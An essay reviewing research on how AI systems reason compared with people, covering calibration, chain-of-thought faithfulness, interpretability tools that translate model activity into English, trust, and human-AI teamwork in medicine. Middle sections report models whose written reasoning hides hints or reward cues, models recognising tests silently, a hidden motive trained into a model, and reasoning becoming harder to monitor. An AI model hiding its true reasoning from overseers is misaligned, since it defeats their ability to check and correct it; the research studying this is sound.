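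Schneier and Sanders also suggest training models to make mistakes that are more like human ones, for example by penalizing unintelligible errors more heavily than ordinary ones. Existing safeguards would then catch more of the models' mistakes. They accept that some of the models' odd behaviour is already human-like. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, just as it can change the result of an opinion poll.

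When a person sounds unsure, it is a useful warning that they may be wrong. Someone is well calibrated if about 90% of the things they call 90% likely turn out to be true. With an AI system, how often it is right, how sure it sounds and how sure the reader becomes can all differ. Suppose a model is right about 70% of the time on some type of medical question, but it writes "this is almost certainly a virus", and the reader takes that to mean 95%. The wording would mislead the reader even if the model's internal activity contained an accurate estimate of 70%.

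Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, draw on earlier research and a workshop with 70 participants. They report that users can treat confidence signals, or simply fluent writing, as evidence that an answer is correct. This is understandable, because a person who writes clearly about a drug interaction has usually studied the subject, but a language model can write clearly about almost anything. People also consider a colleague's reputation and role when judging the colleague's mistakes, and they have much less information of that kind about an AI system.

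### What models expect of people

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five language models from 2024 to predict which of two gambles people would choose. For example, one choice might be between $50 for certain and a 50% chance of $110. The gamble is worth 0.5 × $110 = $55 on average, so a person who maximizes expected value would take it, but many people would prefer the certain $50. The researchers used 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people.

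When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always choosing the higher expected value. People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule, so GPT-4o's predictions correlated at only 0.61 with what people chose. More capable models generally followed the rule more closely, with correlations of 0.57 for Llama 3 8B, 0.80 for Llama 3 70B and over 0.9 for the two GPT-4 models. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier, and GPT-4 Turbo seemed to ignore the probabilities entirely on some problems. GPT-4o's predictions of what monkeys would choose were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions for people were.

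People are predictable enough that earlier researchers had captured the same choices with fairly simple programs trained on the data. Liu and colleagues suggest that the problem lies in the text used to train language models. Books and articles are edited to remove mistakes and faulty logic, so they may make human thinking look better than it is.

People also overestimate how rationally others choose. In a second experiment, the models saw which set of objects a person had chosen and had to infer what the person liked. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those that people drew from the same choices, and both were close to the inferences that follow from assuming the person chose rationally. The models had apparently learned how people expect each other to behave. Because users share the model's assumption, it may seem to them an excellent judge of character and still predict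 their behaviour poorly.

Evidence about newer models is mostly indirect. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) asked GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, to predict individual participants' lottery choices from their age, gender, education and income. Both models did worse in Chinese than in English, even though Chinese was closer to the participants' everyday language. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models had more human-like preferences, but that the most advanced ones often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) still reports systematic gaps between models' risky choices and people's, and urges caution about using models as stand-ins for human participants.

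But a model's own choices can differ from its predictions of people's choices, just as a cautious investor may know that other people gamble. The two later results are about models' own choices, so they can't settle whether the best models of late 2026 still overestimate how rational people are.

### Asking for an explanation

If people can't predict what an AI will do, they might ask it for its reasons or read its reasoning trace. That helps only if the explanation is faithful to the process behind the answer, and Claude's description of how it added 36 and 59 was not. Researchers can rarely observe that process directly, so they usually test faithfulness by looking for inconsistencies.

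*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes several cases in which a model's written reasoning doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. A model might be asked whether river A is longer than river B and, in a separate conversation, whether B is longer than A. If it answers "yes" both times and supports each answer with a different plausible argument, it has probably fitted the arguments to the answers.

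In another test, researchers add a hint to the prompt, such as the user's own guess. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful trace should mention it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites an early experiment in which superficial cues determined models' answers, but the written reasoning justified those answers in other ways. It also cites an experiment in which researchers inserted errors into a model's written steps. The model could still reach the correct answer, so it can't have depended entirely on those steps.

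Reasoning models do better on these tests. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three of them were substantially more faithful than similar models without reasoning training, although that comparison used only one type of hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* also found an improvement on prompts without planted hints, but the traces were still not entirely faithful.

A trace with no false statements may still leave out what a supervisor most needs to know. For example, an AI that ranks job applicants might accurately list the winner's qualifications but not mention that it also favoured her because she went to the manager's old school. *Lie to Me* cites research that uses the term "monitorability" for how well a trace reveals such information, and finds that it varies sharply between families of models.

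Models' reasoning may be getting harder to monitor as they improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. A weak model may need to write out its reasoning on a hard problem, which lets people follow it, while a stronger model can do more of that reasoning internally.

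Even an accurate explanation of one answer may not help the reader predict the next. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues note that explanations of AI advice don't reliably help users work out when a system will fail, and can lead them to rely on it too much or too little.

### Translating internal activity

The alternative is to read the model's internal activity instead of relying on its own account. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns this activity into ordinary English. The tool consists of two modified copies of the model being studied.

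1. The first copy receives the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at one token and writes a short description of it.
2. The second copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers.
3. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and also improves the second copy's ability to make them.

If *h* is the original list and *ĥ* the reconstruction, the goal of training is to minimize the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² (the squared distance between the two). A description that omits something important should make the reconstruction worse. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report that the finished tools recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activity.

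Under this procedure, the two copies could have developed a private code in which, say, the order of the sentences carried the information. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the points, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

In an experiment much like a hint test, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but an instruction elsewhere in the prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the tool's descriptions of its activity did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the change back into numbers and added it to Claude's activity. This made Claude much more likely to give an odd number, so the descriptions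 had evidently captured something that influenced the answer, not just the topic of the prompt.

The tool also suggests that Claude recognises tests more often than it says in writing. In a test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs of this awareness 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations. Nobody can check directly whether Claude "believed" it was in a test, but when the researchers made the tests more realistic, the signs became less common, as they should if the tool was measuring something real.

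The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more accurate than specific ones, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They could check these claims against the text. Claims about what the model was thinking are harder to check, and their error rate could be quite different.

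In another test, automated auditors had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They succeeded in only 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool, compared with less than 3% without it. The tool also takes a lot of compute, since it writes hundreds of tokens for each token it examines. *LatentQA* takes a related approach, training a model to answer open-ended questions about another model's internal activity.

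Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly for a full account of how networks work, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. This work includes tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on these tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

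Plain English may also lack a word for what the tool finds. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for human concepts that people want to teach machines and for machine concepts that people need to learn. A good new word would be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative. They demonstrated this with one word that controlled the length of a model's responses and another that made the responses more varied.

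People already had the concepts of length and variety, so these examples show only that a new word can convey a human concept to a machine. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles had the opposite task of learning a machine's concepts, and they made some progress without having words for them. Names would have made the concepts easier to discuss, but the grandmasters would still have needed the puzzles to learn what the names meant.

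### Prediction without a shared procedure

Predicting what someone will do is different from understanding how they do it. Claude's account of how it did the sum was false, but anyone who believed it would still have predicted the right answer. They would have been wrong only about Claude's errors, for instance by expecting it to forget a carry.

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models, including GPT-5.4, to choose between standard and premium versions of products such as jam. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat or an upgrade, and others as a routine errand. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the purchase was presented as a treat or an upgrade. People's choices shift in the same direction.

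According to the theory that Sun and colleagues were testing, people do this because thinking of something as a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. The researchers varied the price and quality of the premium products to see whether the same was true of ten of the models. Both changes went in the human direction in only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type. If each direction had been decided by tossing a coin, the figure would have been 25%. A shop that used one of these models to stand in for its customers might correctly forecast that a gift display would sell more of the expensive jam, and then misjudge how many customers it would lose by raising the price. (The comparison is with a theory of human choice, so it is only as good as the theory.)

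Everyday communication depends mainly on prediction, especially of how the other side will take a message. Someone who asks an assistant to "tidy up" a report needs to know whether it will correct the commas or delete whole paragraphs, but not how it finds the commas. This is why a person and a model can often understand each other despite thinking differently. It is also why false confidence is so damaging, since it makes it harder to predict when an answer needs checking, which is the most important thing to predict.

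Understanding the procedure becomes important when the two face a new kind of situation, or when one has to work out why the other went wrong. For example, Dr Brandt's good record at the first hospital would have misled anyone who didn't know that he relied on the scanner's mark.

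## Do people trust an AI more when it reasons as they do?

Many people say they would trust an AI more if it reasoned as they do, at least for moral or life-and-death decisions. In experiments, people also give somewhat higher trust ratings to an AI that makes the choices they would make. Showing that similar reasoning causes the trust is harder, because agreement or a clear explanation could have the same effect. People can also trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

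*From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* uses an influential 1995 definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor them. Reliance is the action a person then takes. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues distinguish between handing a task to an AI without seeing its output and adopting its suggestion after seeing it.

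Trust is warranted if the system is good enough at the task, given how serious a mistake would be. For example, patients' trust in Dr Brandt at the new hospital would not have been warranted, even if it was sincere.

### The case for cognitive alignment

In *Position*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor who has to use an AI to decide which dying patient receives a kidney. One AI decides as she would when calm and rested. Another makes similar decisions by a method that she understands but finds foreign. The researchers expect many people to prefer the first AI. They call for research on cognitive alignment, which means building AI that reasons as its user would with enough time and information, and that reports its reasoning faithfully.

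They claim that, when the stakes are high, some people, organisations and governments may only let an AI act for them if it reasons as humans do. One reason is that familiar reasoning may be easier to follow, though they acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly. Another is that people who delegate a moral decision may want it made for what they consider the right reasons. They don't claim that an AI that reasons like a human is always best.

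An AI can match someone's choices without matching their reasoning. Suppose a doctor gives a kidney to whichever patient would gain more years of life, except that anyone who has waited more than five years goes first. A program trained on her choices might instead learn to add up a score:

score = years of life gained + 2 × years waited

Patient A would gain 12 years and has waited one, for a score of 14. Patient B would gain eight and has waited six, for a score of 20. The doctor and the program both choose B. But if B had waited only four years, the program would still choose B, with a score of 16, while the doctor would choose A. Keswani and colleagues point out that several existing systems assume people add up weighted factors, as this program does, whereas many people interviewed about kidney allocation used rules with thresholds.

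### What people said they wanted

Keswani and colleagues surveyed 150 people in the United States about whether they want cognitive alignment, and excluded eight who finished unusually quickly or slowly. They described three types of AI and told participants to assume all three were equally accurate.

| Type | Explains its decisions accurately? | How it reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Process-hidden | No | Not stated |
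| Machine-reasoning | Yes | In a way that can feel foreign and is very different from the participant's own |
| Human-reasoning | Yes | Like "a thoughtful, informed person" |

In total, 86.6% of participants said they could imagine a scenario in which they would prefer the human-reasoning type. Participants then chose a type for each of 16 tasks, ranging from rewriting an email to deciding who gets a ventilator. A statistically significant majority chose human reasoning in five tasks, including advice on a moral dilemma, the allocation of scarce medical treatment, eligibility for bail and military targeting.

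The other 11 tasks had no such majority. Participants leaned towards machine reasoning for fixing software, assessing investment risk and flagging credit card fraud. They leaned towards the process-hidden type for weather forecasts and scheduling meetings, which were also among the tasks where people most often had no preference.

The 86.6% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because participants could answer yes if they could imagine just one scenario, and they weren't asked a matching question about machine reasoning. Many who described their scenario just wanted to know how the AI had reached its answer, which they could also have learned from the machine-reasoning type. One participant cited familiarity, saying that corporate stakeholders distrust reasoning they don't recognise.

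The descriptions also favoured the human-reasoning type by calling the person "thoughtful" and "informed". Someone could choose that option because they expect such a person to reason better than they do. The 16-task result is therefore evidence that people like good human reasoning, but not necessarily their own.

A second part of the survey separated whether an AI reasoned like a human from how easy it was to understand. Participants ranked six systems for two life-or-death uses, kidney allocation and unavoidable car accidents. They ranked a human-reasoning AI that they couldn't modify above a machine-reasoning AI that they could, when both were easy to understand. Likeness seems to have mattered more to them than control. But the wording was again lopsided, because only the human-reasoning AI was described as reasoning the way participants "would want" to.

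More than a quarter of participants said it was essential that the AI in these two cases decide similarly to how they would with enough time and information, and another quarter said it was very desirable. Most said accuracy was essential. Keswani and colleagues also asked how much various qualities would increase trust in low-stakes and high-stakes situations, and scored the answers from 0 to 5.

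| Quality | Average increase from low to high stakes |
|---|---|
| Clear explanation, available in advance | 0.80 |
| Corrects errors or biases the user would be prone to | 0.76 |
| High accuracy and reliability | 0.65 |
| Decision strategy can be adjusted by the user | 0.55 |
| Decides in a similar way to the user | 0.37 |

Higher stakes made every quality more important to participants, but the increase was smallest for similarity. Participants also wanted an AI that corrects their biases, which suggests that they don't want one that copies their own thinking.

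The survey fixed accuracy in advance, so it can't show how much accuracy people would give up for familiar reasoning. Outside a survey, users rarely know how accurate a system is, and they may treat familiar reasoning as a sign that the system is right. Stated trust can also differ from behaviour. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found that 28 reported greater trust, confidence or willingness to use AI, while 11 documented changes in clinicians' behaviour.

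### Dermatologists and a list of familiar features

Keswani and colleagues also cite *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), in which Chanda, Hauser and colleagues built an AI that looks for features dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge of a lesion. The AI diagnoses melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, if it finds at least two such features, and a harmless mole otherwise. In the experiment, 116 clinicians diagnosed images first without AI, then with the AI's diagnoses, and finally with its diagnoses and explanations.

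| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on melanomas and on moles) | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Explanations raised clinicians' trust in the AI by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. They also made clinicians agree with the AI slightly more often. Accuracy rose further, and clinicians agreed with wrong advice more often, but both increases were small enough to be due to chance.

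Chanda and colleagues then examined whether clinicians trusted the AI more when it gave the same reasons as they had. They measured the overlap as

overlap = 2 × features both listed / (features the AI listed + features the clinician listed)

If the AI lists three features and the clinician lists two, with one on both lists, the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4. The overlap averaged 0.27 between the AI and a clinician and 0.28 between two clinicians, so the AI's reasons were about as close to a clinician's as another clinician's were.

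When the clinician and the AI made the same diagnosis, the correlation between the overlap in their reasons and the clinician's trust was only 0.087. It was 0.23 for melanomas and −0.10 for moles. Chanda and colleagues suggest that many clinicians disliked the AI's most common explanation for a mole, which was that it was a type that resembles a melanoma. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that shared reasons increase trust.

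The larger rise in trust is not evidence that clinicians trust an AI more when it reasons as they do, because no group saw accurate explanations in unfamiliar terms. Any clear explanation might have had the same effect. Clinicians also saw the explanations last, when they had more experience with the AI.

Clinicians also did not trust the AI more when it was more confident. In the final phase, the AI displayed confidence figures that the researchers had calibrated. Clinicians' average trust was 6.95 out of 10 when the AI's confidence was high and 6.96 when it was low, although warranted trust should have fallen with the AI's confidence.

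More persuasive explanations can help or harm, depending on how often the AI is right. Suppose they make doctors follow correct advice 3 percentage points more often and wrong advice 5 points more often. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the doctors' accuracy changes by

0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = +1.4 points

With one that is right 60% of the time, the same explanations lower accuracy by 0.2 points. The doctors might trust both systems equally.

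*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a better result from a later experiment, in which 76 dermatologists were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with this kind of explanation than with a standard AI that gave none. Familiar explanations can therefore improve decisions as well as trust, though the comparison still doesn't show that their familiarity helped.

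### Triage without a right answer

Medical triage, deciding which casualties to treat first, is a harder test because experts often disagree and there may be no correct answer. The US defence research agency DARPA runs a programme called In the Moment to investigate whether people are more willing to delegate such decisions to an AI that shares their priorities.

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues studied 64 military medical staff. They measured tendencies such as favouring casualties from one's own unit or protecting one's own safety, then showed each participant decisions by an AI set to match their tendencies, one set to differ and a baseline AI. Participants trusted an AI more the closer its decisions were to their own, with a correlation of about 0.22, which accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in trust.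 When they had to choose which AI to delegate to, they picked the matched one over the baseline 85% of the time.

Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, tested 263 civilians with no medical training. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the AI made the same choice as the participant. Explanations had no statistically reliable effect, whether or not the AI agreed with the participant. The trust survey also covered whether the AI's approach matched the participant's own, so its questions may account for part of the link between agreement and trust.

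Both experiments measured whether the AI made the same decisions, not whether it reasoned the same way. Keswani and colleagues cite Summerville and colleagues, who found that triage experts and members of the public were more willing to delegate to an AI they thought decided as they would. That comes closer to reasoning, but it concerns people's perception of how the AI decided.

People may also distrust an AI simply because it is an AI. British trials in October 2025 removed this influence by letting medics believe they were judging a human "lead medic", who either shared their priorities or didn't. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 announcement by Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, describes the trials but gives no results.

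Trust doesn't seem to require an exact match in reasoning. Keswani and colleagues cite research in which medics were willing to delegate to colleagues who accepted more or less personal risk than they did, within a professional range. But medics who ignored group membership were often unwilling to delegate to someone who put their own group first.

When there is no right answer, an AI that shares a medic's priorities may deserve that medic's trust because it does what the medic would want, but it doesn't automatically deserve other people's trust. If the medic favours his own unit, for example, a casualty from another unit has good reason not to trust an AI that does the same.

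### Should trust follow performance?

Korteling and colleagues argue that trust should depend mainly on how well a system performs. People trust aeroplanes and mobile phones without understanding them, because others have tested them thoroughly. Human explanations are a poor model, since people have little access to the processes behind their own decisions. A black box that gives no explanations may be more trustworthy than one that gives made-up ones. Requiring systems to use reasoning that people can follow could also rule out better solutions.

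People can trust an AI more than they should because its reasoning seems familiar. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which people considered an AI more accurate when its errors resembled human ones. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, an interview study about a tool for heart patients, trust depended partly on whether the results fitted clinicians' intuitions. A doctor who trusts an AI only when it confirms her intuition will ignore it when her intuition is wrong. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that people already tend to trust AI too much, even in serious decisions, and that AI systems should estimate this tendency and counteract it where necessary.

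Performance is the better guide when someone can measure it under realistic conditions. For example, a biopsy can settle whether a lesion was melanoma. But good performance may not carry over to new conditions, as with the pneumonia network that had learned to tell hospitals apart. Airline passengers don't need to know how an engine works, but they benefit from engineers who understand it and can predict when it will fail.

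This is an argument for accurate explanations more than for familiar ones. If Dr Brandt had said that he judged scans by a mark in the corner, Dr Adams would have found his reasoning bizarre, and the hospital would have learned why not to trust him elsewhere. A familiar explanation about the shape of the lesion would have been reassuring but false. Familiarity helps once an explanation is accurate, because a doctor can check a claim about black dots at the edge of a lesion more easily than one about a pattern she has never learned to recognise.

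### Accuracy, and reasoning a user would disown

Keswani and colleagues agree that accuracy is one of the most important grounds for trust, but they reply to critics that human-like reasoning doesn't have to reduce accuracy and hasn't always done so in early attempts. The melanoma AI's results support this reply. It scored 81%, compared with 80% for the same kind of network trained without dermatologists' features, a difference well within the margin of error.

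That result comes from a field where experts already know many useful features. Chanda and colleagues accept that their design gives up the chance to find patterns that people haven't noticed. The loss could be much greater in other fields. A chess program limited to grandmasters' concepts, for example, would probably be weaker than AlphaZero.

Another objection is that modelling one person's reasoning would take too much data. Keswani and colleagues suggest starting with narrow tasks and asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. Because stated reasons can be wrong, they recommend checking them against other evidence. Researchers could track which information a person looks at first, or change a factor the person called important and see whether the choice changes.

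These checks may reveal reasoning that the person would disown. Keswani and colleagues imagine a hiring manager who says she values educational diversity but strongly favours graduates of elite universities in her choices. An AI trained only on those choices would copy that preference. They propose showing her the conflict and asking whether to change the AI's model of her reasoning or the decisions themselves. Users could also mark reasoning for the AI to avoid, such as habits that appear when they are tired. The aim is for the AI to follow reasoning that the user endorses, though the researchers admit there is little evidence on how best to resolve such conflicts.

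This reply explains how people can want an AI that both thinks like them and corrects their biases. But the user still decides which corrections to accept, and the same biases may affect that decision. If the manager believes that elite graduates make better employees, she will approve the rule and trust the AI that applies it. She would be right to trust it to act on her reasons, but that wouldn't make them good reasons for choosing whom to hire.

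## Does thinking alike make people and AI systems better partners?

Thinking alike helps people and AI systems with some kinds of joint work and hinders them with others. They benefit from making different errors when they pool their judgments, because each can catch mistakes that the other misses. But acting together, like two cooks in a small kitchen, is usually easier if they do things in similar ways, because each has to anticipate the other.

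### Two judges

Suppose a radiologist and an AI each judge 80% of scans correctly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of scans, so together they could reach 96% accuracy. If they always err on the same scans, both are wrong on 20%, and their joint accuracy can't exceed 80%.

The pair only gets close to 96% if someone can tell which judge to believe. With unrelated errors, both are right on 64% of scans and exactly one is right on 32%. If the pair settles a share *q* of these disagreements correctly, then

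accuracy = 0.64 + 0.32*q*

Settling the disagreements by coin toss (*q* = 0.5) gives 80%, which is no better than either judge alone. Settling three quarters of them correctly gives 88%.

It is harder for two judges to gain from working together when one is much better. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the radiologist 70%, they disagree on 34% of scans, and the AI is right in about 79% of those disagreements. The pair beats the AI alone only if it settles a larger share of them correctly. A radiologist who is good at spotting the AI's errors, but doesn't settle that many disagreements correctly, will make the result worse by overriding the AI.

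Three or more judges can settle disagreements by vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated errors, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. But if two of them are copies of one AI that make the same mistakes, they always outvote the third, and accuracy falls back to 80%. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, and adding an AI to a human group or a person to an AI group helped. The researchers attribute this to people and AI models making systematically different errors.

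### When each can correct the other

In most workplaces, one person sees the AI's answer and decides. Researchers speak of synergy, or complementarity, when the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out exactly when this happens for yes/no decisions. They classify each case by whether the person's first judgment, the AI's judgment and the final decision were correct. If the final decision always follows the two when they agree, the gains are

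gain over the AI = P(person right, AI wrong, final right) − P(person wrong, AI right, final wrong)

gain over the person = P(person wrong, AI right, final right) − P(person right, AI wrong, final wrong)

The first line compares how often the person was right to overrule the AI with how often they were wrong to. Campagner and colleagues call a positive result "human correction". The second line compares how often the AI changed the person's mind for the better with how often it did so for the worse, and a positive result is "algorithmic correction". Synergy requires both results to be positive. If the final decision sometimes differs from an answer that the person and the AI both gave, each gain also rises by the share of joint mistakes corrected and falls by the share of joint correct answers changed to wrong ones.

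The researchers applied these conditions to seven sets of medical decisions. In each set, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns below are calculated from the published counts.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Clinician wrong at first, rejected correct AI advice | Clinician right at first, accepted wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
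| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 84% | 9% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 59% | 14% |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 63% | 15% |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 66% | 15% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 19% | 10% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 66% | 22% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 23% | 36% |

Only the last three tasks showed synergy. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who overruled it wrongly more often than rightly. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it.

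The counts fit better with clinicians deferring to the AI too little, rather than too much. In those four tasks, clinicians who started with the wrong answer rejected correct advice 59% to 84% of the time, and those who started with the right answer rarely gave it up. They would have done better by following the AI more often, which is consistent with the arithmetic for unequal judges.

Campagner and colleagues also recommend that designers give AI a distinct perspective instead of having it simulate human reasoning. Their data show that making different errors isn't enough for clinicians and AI to do better together. On knee MRIs, both were wrong in 5.4% of cases, close to the 4.7% expected if their errors were unrelated, but clinicians using the AI did worse than the AI alone. On colorectal lesions, both were wrong in 13.0% of cases, about twice the 6.3% expected, yet together they did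 about three points better than the better of the two alone. The clinicians in the colorectal study had fewer opportunities to correct the AI or learn from it, but made better use of them.

Only one of the five tasks with a simulated AI showed synergy, while both tasks with a real AI did. These are too few tasks to draw a conclusion from, but a simulated AI's errors may give people different clues than a real AI's errors do.

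### Hundreds of experiments

People usually do better with an AI's help than alone, but the two together usually do worse than the better of them would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

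They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. A value of 0.5 means one average is half a standard deviation higher than the other.

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
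| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The last row of the update uses only 171 of its 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. It also compares the pair with either the person or the AI alone, whichever scored higher. The higher score is sometimes due to luck, so the comparison slightly overstates how well one does alone. An organisation also has to choose between a person and an AI before it knows which will score higher.

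In the 2024 analysis, the result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, working with the AI improved on their performance by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Two tasks from one earlier experiment, which used the same design and an AI of the same accuracy, show this contrast. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

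The results also depended on the kind of task, with a loss of 0.27 when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options and a gain of 0.19 when it was to create something, such as a text or an image. The gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically reliable. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, since a person can decide what a picture should show and leave the routine detail to the AI. In decision tasks, the person and the AI usually each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three of the experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the job in advance.

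The update supports this idea, since experiments with some division of labour showed more improvement over people alone and more synergy. But those experiments may have differed in other ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues treat the idea as a hypothesis to test. They also found that AI systems that explained their answers helped people more, whereas the 2024 analysis found no such effect.

AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Errors in individual results are likely, but they would have to be strongly biased in one direction to reverse the main finding. A more serious limitation is the age of the models, because the update includes only peer-reviewed experiments and peer review takes time. If AI systems have since overtaken people at more of these tasks, the arithmetic suggests that synergy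 in whole decisions has become harder to achieve.

### Whose answer comes first

The clinicians in the seven medical tasks gave their own answer first and often stuck to it. People who see the AI's answer first can make the opposite mistake, anchoring on it and adjusting too little even when they have reason to move further away.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe this as giving the AI's answer too much weight. In a simplified version of their model, someone who predicts whether a student will pass combines two pieces of evidence:

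odds of a pass = (odds from the student's record) × (odds from the AI's prediction)^β

Suppose the record favours a pass by 3 to 1, and the AI's prediction favours a fail by 2 to 1. With the correct weight, β = 1, the odds of a pass are 3 × ½ = 1.5, so the person should predict a pass. Someone who anchors with β = 2 gets odds of 3 × ¼ = 0.75 and predicts a fail.

Rastogi and colleagues tested whether more time would help by asking 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course. Participants practised on 15 students and were told that the AI was 85% accurate. They then made 36 predictions while seeing the AI's answer, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. In eight cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction to see whether people would notice.

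People rejected these reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25, though the trend was only just statistically reliable. For the other 28 predictions, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time however long they had, so extra time didn't make them more likely to disagree in general.

The AI was right on 58.3% of all the predictions it showed, which means that about seven of those 28 were genuine mistakes. Extra time apparently did little to help people spot them. These mistakes probably involved students whose records were misleading. People saw the same records, so extra time could help them use that information but couldn't supply what was missing.

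In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave people 25 seconds when the AI was unsure and 10 seconds when it was confident. Overall accuracy was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time. But people who also saw the AI's confidence rejected more of its answers when it was both unsure and wrong.

Asking people to commit to an answer first protects them from anchoring on the AI, but the medical results show that it also has a drawback. Campagner and colleagues suggest training people on examples of an AI's errors, or having the AI withhold its answer when it is likely to be wrong. Either would help people with the important task of knowing when to switch answers.

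### Acting together

When partners have to coordinate as they work, an unexpected move by one of them does damage, however clever it is. Two people carrying a sofa down a staircase, for example, need to choose the same route. If one turns left and the other right, both choices are wrong, even if either would have worked had they agreed.

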